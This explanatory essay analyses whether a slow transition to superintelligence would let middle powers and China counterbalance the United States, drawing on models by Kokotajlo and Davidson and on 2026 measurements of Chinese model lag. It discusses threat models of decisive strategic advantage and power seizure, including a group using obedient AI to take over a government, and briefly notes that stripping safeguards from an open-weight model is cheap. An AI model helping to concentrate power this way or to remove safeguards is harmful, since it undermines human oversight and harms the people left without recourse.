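# Whether a slow transition to advanced AI would let middle powers and China form a counterweight to the United States

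## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but American companies lead the attempt and Chinese companies follow. Many people who write about the subject think the first country to succeed could dominate all the others. Whether it could may depend on how fast AI improves in the final stage before superintelligence. On one view, if AI improves gradually over many years (a slow transition), other states will have time to catch up with the United States or combine against it, leaving it powerful but unable to dominate them. This view also holds that a world with several centres of power would be better, because a state that nobody can resist tends to abuse its position.

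The idea has recently moved from forecasting into policy proposals. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the proposal with five others. Seven years earlier, he had written one of the clearest statements of the prediction in order to argue against it.

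### From slow progress to a coalition

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrased a view he had heard several times in conversation. Sudden jumps in technology are very rare, it ran, and no single project is likely to out-invent the rest of the world. Progress will be continuous, and trade and theft will spread it among many projects. The leader's rivals will therefore be only slightly weaker, and "coalitions will act to counterbalance the technological advantage of the frontrunner". Proponents, he reported, often cited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. (Kokotajlo's own counterargument had a flaw, which Kokotajlo later called "a big mistake".)

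The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord expressed a version of the same idea in an essay. They called a takeoff slow if AI took years or decades to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, and fast if this took months, weeks or days. They thought a slow takeoff would be more likely to leave several powerful actors, because companies would license out copies of their systems and competitors would have time to improve their alternatives. In the short term, that would keep something close to the existing balance of power. They were not sure it would be good overall.

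Applied to states, the prediction is a chain:

1. AI advances slowly.
2. Capability spreads from the leader to others, by sale, publication, copying or theft.
3. Several states therefore stay close to the leader.
4. Those states come to see the leader as a common threat.
5. They combine before the leader is out of reach.

Christiano's work supports the technological part of this claim. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and that this AI would already give military capabilities almost as great. A follower one step behind would then be far from helpless. The argument leaves open whether governments would recognise a threat and act on it together. Christiano was also less certain about the technology than the people citing him might suggest. He gave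 a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The claim rests partly on the idea that capability spreads. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but left the overall balance of power unchanged, and is now in every developed country. The comparison holds if AI is "only" as important as electricity, which is disputed. In *The AI Balance of Power*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal acknowledges that middle-sized AI powers hope for a multipolar world. But he warns that if building models still requires huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI can rapidly improve itself, these powers will never catch up.

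The last step in the argument works only if the coalition forms in time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could sensibly sign, since a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share, and a coalition that forms too late likewise has little left to bargain with.

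The prediction assumes slow progress, which leaves four other links to assess. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the ones before it have held, the whole chain has about a 41 per cent chance of holding. The numbers are only an illustration, but a chain can be more likely to fail than to hold even when every link in it seems likely.

### Hegemons, balancers and middle powers

The political links use terms from international relations. A hegemon is a state so much stronger than the others that it can set the rules of the international order. The United States has been one within the Western Hemisphere since the late nineteenth century.

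Balancing means checking a stronger state, either by building up one's own strength or by allying with others. Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants a more restrained American foreign policy, calls the first internal balancing and the second external balancing in its explainer *Grand Strategy* (2024). The arms build-ups of the Cold War were internal balancing, while the understanding between the United States and China against the Soviet Union was external. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger state, as Italy did in June 1940 when it joined Germany while France was collapsing. Hedging means keeping ties with two rival powers to avoid depending on either. Kazakhstan, for example, joined the American-led grouping on AI supply chains in June 2026 and became a founding member of the Chinese-led AI organisation three weeks later, according to the Associated Press report *As the US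 and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (ABC News, 2026).

Scholars disagree about whether states normally balance against a dominant power or bandwagon with it. Balance-of-power theorists expect states to join forces against a would-be hegemon. Defense Priorities notes that others think states balance only while the contest is open, and that once a hegemon has established itself, weaker states have no choice but to bandwagon. If they are right, the coalition would have to form before the United States establishes itself as a hegemon. Perceived threat also varies with distance. NATO's eastern members, for example, fear Russia more than its western members do. It is unclear how far that pattern holds when the pressure comes from control over access to a model in someone else's data centre.

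"Middle power" is a contested term. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models but matter as markets or rule-makers. It treats France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though with too little computing power to count as frontier developers. That definition suits a study of regulation, but a question about coercion needs a wider one, so here a middle power is any state other than the United States and China with substantial economic, military or supply-chain power. Japan is a clear example, and AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* also lists India, Canada and much of Europe.

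Middle powers have options other than forming a coalition. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends four approaches: specialising in one part of the AI supply chain, aligning with one of the superpowers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging. Only sharing sovereignty looks much like a coalition, and aligning with the United States would strengthen the country the coalition is supposed to check.

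The last term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo's later reassessment, defines it roughly as the capability to "take over the world". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to sustain its position indefinitely. No state has ever had such an advantage. A country that could destroy every rival's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation would probably qualify.

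### What a short lead might be worth

The most forceful case against the prediction came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. At the time, he rated Chinese models as at best comparable to those from second-tier American labs, and he described a race between two countries, with the democracies siding with the United States. But his argument about the value of a lead applies to any follower.

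Aschenbrenner argued that a state with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, working day and night. They could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what such a gap does on a battlefield. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, but he estimated that its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He concluded that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of only months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

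Aschenbrenner thought the advantage would probably hold even against nuclear-armed states, which might seem safe from the treatment Iraq received. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the nuclear weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per calendar year, so a lead of two or three years does correspond to the 20- or 30-year gap in the Gulf War. A one-year lead corresponds to a gap of ten years or slightly more, and the Gulf War is no evidence about a gap that size. The war is also little evidence about the case the prediction concerns, in which one advanced state faces many slightly less advanced ones, because Iraq fought alone and lost to a coalition.

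*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several more general doubts. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Sceptics of rapid change note that brilliant designs still have to go through procurement and production. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Aschenbrenner partly agreed with them. He thought security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished models unless the labs improved it, but that a lead would be decisive if the United States kept it.

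None of this is conclusive, since nobody has seen the weapons in question, and Rendall and colleagues think the effects are very hard to predict. But the possibility is serious enough to weaken any version of the prediction that assumes staying "only a little behind" is automatically safe.

### Three quantities inside the word "slow"

The claim's reliability depends on how fast frontier AI advances, how fast its capabilities spread to others, and how long states need to form a coalition. The word "slow" does not distinguish between these.

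A transition to advanced AI can count as slow and still feel like an upheaval to foreign ministry officials. A common test of a slow takeoff is whether the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the world economy's current rate.

How far a lag sets a follower back depends on the pace of military progress. Let *p* be that pace relative to the twentieth century, and *L* the number of calendar years by which followers trail. The gap is then *p* × *L* ordinary years, meaning years of progress at the twentieth-century pace. Suppose a gap becomes dangerous at 20 ordinary years, the low end of the Gulf War gap. A follower reaches that point by falling two years behind if *p* is 10, but ten years behind if *p* is 2. The prediction is therefore right on its core point,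 that slower progress makes any given lag less dangerous.

*p* does not determine *L*. The lag also depends on what the leader sells, publishes and fails to protect, so a leader that keeps its research secret can gradually extend its lead even when progress is slow. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses a matrix with one axis for the speed of frontier progress and another for the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. The axes are not fully independent, because progress that comes from ever more computing power may be fast and may also favour whoever has the most of it. But in one of the matrix's four worlds, progress is slow and the gap is large, so the prediction fails even though its starting condition is true.

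Coalition time runs from when governments recognise the danger to when the leader is out of reach. A slow transition does not necessarily lengthen it. Governments that notice in the twelfth year of a fifteen-year transition have three years to act, while those that notice in the first year of a six-year transition have five. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected slow progress to spread concern about AI safety widely through society, and perhaps alarm about American power would spread the same way. The policy writer Anton Leicht is less hopeful about governments, and in *The Awareness Gap* describes middle powers as too unaware to secure computing power and access to models before demand for them becomes painfully obvious.

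Waiting also weakens middle powers. Forethought, a research organisation that has drafted a strategy for them, points out that their leverage shrinks as the United States pulls further ahead. The prediction therefore holds only if progress is slow enough, or diffusion fast enough, to keep the American lead from becoming dangerously large, and if governments are alert enough to organise while they still have something to withhold.

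### What would count as a counterweight

A counterweight is a group of states that together can stop the hegemon from imposing its will, with or without a formal alliance. This definition covers many arrangements, and the prediction looks much more plausible for some than for others.

The weakest form of counterweight is a shared ability to deter American coercion. Its members could do this without matching American AI if they could make coercion do the United States more harm than good, for instance by withholding chips or chip-making equipment, or because some of them have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. They would not have to act as a bloc, provided each could credibly turn to China if the United States cut it off.

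Technological independence is more demanding. It requires the group to run AI good enough that losing American models would hurt but not be ruinous. Brookings thinks no coalition of middle powers can come close to matching American spending, and advises them to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control and security matter more than cost. That would protect the most important systems but leave the rest dependent on American models.

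The strongest counterweight would be a military alliance able to deter or defeat the United States. It would almost certainly have to include China, so countries like Japan and India, which have territorial disputes with China, would have to treat the United States as the greater danger. Many countries may see both as dangers. Gideon Rachman warned in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that dominance of AI by both the United States and China would deepen smaller nations' dependence.

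The low threshold is much easier to reach, but the leverage it gives is also easier to lose. A veto based on chip-making equipment lasts only until the United States can make the equipment itself, which superintelligence would presumably help it do.

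## Two models of whether followers can keep up

Two simple models help in thinking about how far ahead the United States might get before a coalition forms. Kokotajlo's model is based on research ideas, which a leader can publish or keep secret. The other, by Tom Davidson of Forethought, is based on economic output and assumes that advanced AI will make large economies grow faster than small ones. Together, the models show what has to be true for followers to stay close, though neither is a forecast.

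### Hoarding ideas

Kokotajlo wanted to answer an objection he often heard, that no project could take over the world unless it produced more innovations than everyone else combined. In his model, each project discovers ideas at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard them. It can use all public ideas plus those in its own hoard.

A project can get ahead and stay ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the leader discovers 12 ideas a year, each of ten rivals discovers 10, and all of them publish half of what they find. After five years there are 280 public ideas. The leader also has 30 private ideas, and each rival has 25. The leader made only about 11 per cent of the discoveries, but it can use more ideas than any rival, and its margin grows every year.

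Kokotajlo used history to estimate how big a lead would be decisive. He borrowed the Elo ratings used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. One of his examples was the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910. Another was that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and AI makes change 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

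This historical comparison is shaky. Kokotajlo said he was no historian, and nobody can test a war between forces from 1939 and forces from 1910. By his own account, several states were always at the forefront during the Industrial Revolution and kept each other in check, so none had a 30-year lead over all the others.

Kokotajlo thought an AI company might manage what those states could not. It could "go quiet" for about five years, living on money from investors or a government, and keep its discoveries secret while still using everyone else's. Leaks and spying would be only slightly faster than they are now, because they would still depend on humans and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy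 leaks far more than a single AI project does. He put the chance of a decisive strategic advantage, even with gradual progress, at more than 30 per cent.

### The mistake

Kokotajlo had mixed up two measures of a lead. One is the number of ideas the leader has that its rival lacks. The other is the time the rival would need to reach the leader's present position.

Suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, which makes the lead one year. Now suppose research speeds up until the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and that by then the leader is 200 ideas ahead. The lead has doubled in ideas but fallen to about ten weeks in time, because the rival can now cover 200 ideas in a fifth of a year.

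*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares a leading AI project and its follower to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. This represents the case where no project shares anything. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind supplies 90 per cent of the acceleration, the distance between the cars grows only a little, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

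Some algebra shows how much depends on the wind. Let each project's own research go faster in proportion to the ideas it can use. Let *s* be the share of the leader's new ideas that come from its own secret research, with the rest coming from public sources. The lead in ideas then grows at *s* times the rate at which the overall pace grows. If *s* stays constant while the pace rises by a factor of *M*, the lead in ideas is multiplied by *M*^*s* and the lead in time by *M*^(*s* − 1). For a leader that starts 100 ideas and one year ahead, a tenfold rise in pace has these effects:

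| Share of the leader's progress that is secret | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 year |
| 50% | 316 | 16 weeks |
| 30% | 200 | 10 weeks |
| 10% | 126 | 7 weeks |
| 0% | 100 | 5 weeks |

The example above, with its ten-week lead, is the 30 per cent row. If the pace rose a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the lead in that row would be about 400 ideas. If the pace rose only tenfold but the leader kept all its progress secret, the lead would be 1,000 ideas. The share of the world's progress that is common property therefore matters at least as much as the pace of progress.

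### Which lead decides power

A commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. He replied that it might, and that a better model would probably use the lead in ideas.

The lead in ideas does seem the better measure for predicting the outcome of a battle, which depends on how much better one side's weapons are. It measures the same gap, *p* × *L*, in different units. At the old pace of 100 ideas a year, a lead of 200 ideas is two ordinary years of progress. The leader in the example has therefore become stronger relative to its rival, even though its lead in time has shrunk by four-fifths. Two ordinary years is still far short of the 20 or 30 that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had in mind.

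The lead in time matters because the leader has to turn its ideas into weapons designs, build the weapons in quantity and use them before its rivals know the same things. Ten weeks is not long for that, even with very good factories.

A decisive advantage probably requires a lead that is large both in calendar time and in years of progress at the ordinary pace. For example, suppose a leader starts three years ahead and the pace of progress then rises a hundredfold. If all its progress is secret, it ends up 300 ordinary years ahead and has three calendar years in which to use the advantage. If only 30 per cent is secret, it ends up about 12 ordinary years ahead, and its rivals reach its present position in about six weeks.

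Kokotajlo came to think that his corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, at least where progress is spread among many projects. He still thought that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. The table is less favourable to the leader than his estimate, but it holds the secret share constant. That share would rise if the leader's hoard let it do research faster than everyone else.

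Much of this debate was about companies, and a state is in a stronger position. Christiano told Kokotajlo that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war with ease, but he doubted that smaller entities such as corporations could do the same. A country can also raise *s* even if its companies keep no secrets from each other. For example, American labs could share their discoveries with each other while export controls keep those discoveries from foreigners.

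Other countries could in turn share research among themselves and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo gave two replies to this idea in 2019. The first was that AI research depends on a few unusually able people talking face to face, so pooling it would be harder than organising an embargo. The second was that a successful coalition would be another project that might get a decisive advantage. The first is a real difficulty for a group of states with labs in different countries. The second is a reason to care who leads a counterweight, but not an argument against having one.

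### Growth that feeds on itself

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant simply by growing until it produced nearly everything, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

This cannot happen under ordinary growth. If two economies grow at 3 per cent a year, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Davidson thought this would change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI and robots able to do the mental and physical work that people do. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to pay for still more workers. Growth would get faster as the economy got bigger.

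He modelled this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* · *Y*₀ · *t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. The equation is equivalent to a growth rate of *k* × *Y*, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. When *t* reaches 1 / (*k* · *Y*₀), the bottom of the fraction is zero and output is infinite. No real economy could do that. The date is better read as the point at which growth becomes explosive, until it runs into physical limits.

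Suppose world output is 100, with the United States producing 25 and everyone else 75, and *k* is 0.0004. If the rest of the world trades as a single bloc, it initially grows at 3 per cent a year and the United States at 1 per cent. In the model, the bloc's output becomes infinite after about 33 years, while the United States alone would take 100. By year 30, the American share of world output has fallen from 25 per cent to about 5.

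If the rest were instead split into five separate blocs of 15, each would need about 167 years, so the United States would reach that point first. It would produce about 60 per cent of the total after 90 years and more than 90 per cent after 99, even though its own economy is the same in both cases. A different *k* would change all the dates but not the order.

The 50 per cent threshold matters in Davidson's argument because a bloc with more than half of world output is larger than any that could form against it, so it wins however well its opponents cooperate. A smaller bloc can win if its opponents stay divided. The rest of the world does not have to unite completely to stop the United States. In the example, a single bloc of 26 would be enough.

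Davidson's countries, like Kokotajlo's two cars with no wind, follow the same curve, with the larger one a fixed number of years ahead. In one of Davidson's calculations, the leader's economy starts 50 per cent larger than the follower's and grows at 3 per cent a year, which puts it 14 years ahead. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large as the follower's.

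The acceleration is speculative. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, and no acceleration has appeared in world growth figures so far. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projected world growth of 3.1 per cent in both 2026 and 2031. But the IMF warned in October 2026 that the AI boom and high energy costs were widening the divide between economies, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026).

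### Who could pass 50 per cent

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses IMF forecasts from October 2026, puts US output at $32.64 trillion out of $128 trillion and China's at $21.55 trillion, or about 17 per cent. The European Union produces about 18 per cent. Canada, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan together produce about 6 per cent, according to *Chart of the week* (2025) from ICAEW, the British accountancy body.

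China's economy is larger than that of the United States when measured at purchasing power parity, which corrects for price differences so that a haircut counts the same in every country. On that measure, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China 19.6 per cent of world output in 2025, the United States 14.6 and India 8.2.

The table shows totals for some possible combinations. "Partners" means the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan. The figures come from several rounds of IMF estimates, so any total could be off by a point or so.

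| Combination | Share at market rates (%) | Share at purchasing power parity (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 26 | 15 |
| United States and EU | 44 | 28 |
| United States, EU, United Kingdom and Japan | 50 | 34 |
| United States and all partners | 56 | 39 |
| Partners without the United States | 31 | 24 |
| Partners and China | 48 | 44 |
| Partners, China and India | 51 | 52 |

At market rates, the United States' partners are pivotal in Davidson's model. They could lift either side past half of world output, taking the United States to 56 per cent, or China and India from about 20 per cent to 51. Without them, the United States could pass half only by enlisting nearly every other country except China, and China could not do so even if every remaining country joined it. The American group also needs nearly all of the partners to take part, since without the European Union it reaches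 just 38 per cent. The partners jointly produce more than the United States does and could be the largest bloc if they acted as one, but they have rarely managed to do so. At purchasing power parity, China needs them less, because it and the other countries outside the American group have about 61 per cent of world output.

Davidson wrote that the United States and its allies already have more than half of world output. This is true at market exchange rates but not at purchasing power parity, where even the full group falls well short. Market rates better measure what a country can buy abroad, such as chips or machine tools, but purchasing power parity is probably more relevant to the model, in which a bloc stops trading with outsiders and grows on its own resources. A Western bloc might therefore be less certain to outgrow everyone else than Davidson's figure suggests.

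He also thought the United States might pass half of world output on its own. Britain's share rose eightfold as it industrialised, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (This multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, because multiplying its 25 per cent share by eight would give an impossible 200 per cent.) The comparison is loose, because Britain's share rose from only about 1 per cent in 1500 to about 8 per cent in 1900, which is no evidence that a country can go from a quarter of world output to most of it.

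### What might hold the leader back

In the simplest version of the model, the biggest country always wins. Trade changes that by letting smaller countries grow as if they were one large economy. It also limits what the United States could gain by bargaining. If the United States refused to trade with a united bloc three times its size, its share of the world economy would shrink towards zero, so it could not credibly threaten to walk away. The threat would be credible from a country or bloc with more than half of the world economy.

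Even then, cutting off trade would hurt the United States, because no country makes everything it needs. To produce chips, for example, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making lithography machines. Forethought imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States began with more than half of world output, it would still have more than half and would still be on course to outgrow the rest. It might accept the loss, decouple gradually to reduce it, or threaten a break to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

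This argument depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. An economy that doubles every year recovers from a two-thirds loss in about 19 months. At 3.1 per cent growth, recovery takes about 36 years. No elected government and few dictators would choose so long a recovery. So in a slow transition, dependence on foreign suppliers should restrain the United States much more than it does in Davidson's scenario, at least until growth becomes very fast.

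Davidson found diffusion the most convincing objection. Copying is easier than inventing, which helped Japan, South Korea and later China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. AI seems to spread in the same way. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a published graph of performance against computing power by itself made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers. It is hard to see how any government could stop a rival from buying one robot and taking it apart.

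Spreading the technology would also make a lot of money. AI provides mental labour, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and physical labour, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson expected American AI systems to show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots to build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of the gains.

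To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid sales that made American companies and the country richer, and it would risk losing the customers to China. Each sale looks good to the company making it but reduces the whole country's share of the future world economy. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. Davidson was unsure whether any country would make that effort, and called this the most uncertain part of his argument.

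He described two ways it might happen. A small group could seize power in the United States, use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and block any trade it chose. Or the United States and its allies could extend their existing controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He thought the second was probably the most likely route. It is a problem for the prediction, because the middle powers would be helping to build the dominant bloc.

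They might also be its next victims. Davidson imagined 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to form the first bloc. This could happen to American allies. The United States and Japan alone would have a slim majority within the 56 per cent bloc in the table, and could in principle drop the other members once the bloc had outgrown China.

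Davidson gave several reasons why the fear might not stop them. Some governments would take the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared commitment to democracy might hold the bloc together, or AI might let its members sign agreements that nobody could break. A country that outgrew the world on its own would not have this problem, because its government could stop half the economy from splitting off. The point about democracy is less reassuring for an ally than for an American, because it depends on the United States staying committed to the same ideology as its partners for as long as it has the power to abandon them.

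A temporary lead could also become permanent. Countries catch up when the leader reaches the limits of technology, but by then the leader might have taken most of the resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country had 90 per cent of world output when space industry became practical and claimed the same share of that energy, other countries could not undo its advantage by copying its technology later. Davidson left open whether a country with only 60 per cent could take nearly everything.

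Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on middle powers, objected to Davidson that economic dominance does not guarantee control. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which would probably let the leading country destroy its rivals' nuclear forces at some point. That may be right, but it abandons the peaceful route to dominance that made his argument distinctive. Canada and Japan have no nuclear weapons, so they would lack this protection in any case.

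### Can people copy fast enough?

Kokotajlo thought Davidson was too optimistic about diffusion, for a reason that goes back to Kokotajlo's 2019 argument about leaks. Engineers need months or years to reverse-engineer a new product and set up their own production. AI that sped up the leader's research a hundredfold would not speed up those engineers, so their copy would be obsolete by the time it was ready. Spying would also get harder, because once AI systems did all the sensitive research, there would be no human employees to recruit.

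Davidson answered that the countries copying the leader would have AI too. If AI makes it 100 times faster to invent something from scratch, it should also make it at least 100 times faster to reinvent it with a working example to copy. Kokotajlo accepted this for countries with equally good AI, but thought the leader would be the only one with superintelligence for months, perhaps years. He reckoned that in a very fast transition, a rival six months behind might do research at only a hundredth of the leader's speed.

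Davidson conceded that Germany, using Chinese AI six months behind the frontier, might be too slow to catch up. But he thought it might still manage if American companies competed to sell it their best systems, or if AI progress reached a plateau while robots and factories would still take years to build, giving others time to get AI that was nearly as good. Kokotajlo expected AI progress and industrial growth to overlap, so that the leader would already have more than half of the useful industrial capacity by the time anyone matched its AI. He thought even a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

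They were arguing mostly about a fast transition, and Kokotajlo's objection is much weaker in a slow one. Suppose human engineers take a year to copy a machine. If progress is 100 times as fast as it was in the twentieth century, the finished copy is out of date by a century of progress at the old pace. If progress is only twice as fast, the copy is out of date by two years of progress at that pace, and they can probably still sell it.

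## How far behind the United States the others are in 2026

By most measurements, the best Chinese AI models of 2026 appeared four to eight months after American models of about the same ability. European developers were probably a little further behind. These figures are the closest available estimate of *L*, the number of calendar years by which followers trail, but they exclude unreleased models and do not directly measure economic or military strength.

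An eight-month lag is short by the Gulf War standard. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as it did in the twentieth century, the lag would equal less than seven years of progress at the twentieth-century pace. Technology would have to advance 30 times as fast for the lag to equal 20 years.

### Measuring a lag in months

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated up to then. CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing that treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Every model has an ability *θ* and every task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

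1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

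DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only about two months. Much of the difference between that figure and CAISI's comes from the choice of tests. In one mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78. CAISI's figure is probably more accurate, because developers cannot train their models on a test they have never seen and CAISI chose its tests before it had the results.

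Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as an American model six months older. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found an even smaller gap in hacking. On 70 short tasks, the best open-weight models matched American ones four or five months older. In 2025, the institute had found lags of six to ten months.

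| Chinese model | Ability | Comparable American model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were an average of four months, or eight index points, behind the best closed ones.

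The eight-point gap and the four-month lag do not quite match. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, eight points would take seven months, whereas a four-month lag implies that the frontier is gaining about 24 points a year. Averages over short periods are noisy, but Kokotajlo's corrected model would predict this mismatch when progress speeds up, because followers can then get closer in time without getting closer in capability.

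Some people think China has already caught up. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and on one independent index only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the model had disproved the conventional belief in a lag of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

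Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes asked it to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. A model can evidently be weeks behind in general office work but much further behind in hacking, which matters more to an army.

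### What the laboratories keep back

Most of these comparisons use models that anyone can buy or download. American companies also have stronger models that they do not release, so the true lead is larger than the published one. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give some idea of how much larger, because they included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. On the browser exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and GLM-5.2 scored 21, so comparing GLM-5.2 only with GPT-5.5 would miss almost half of the gap.

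Withholding Mythos Preview did not preserve that lead for long. In September 2026, five months after Anthropic declined to release it, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a comparable level. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House select committee on China, concluded that nobody should still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. The committees want tougher policies, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, and five months is close to six. But anyone can download the Z.ai model, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars.

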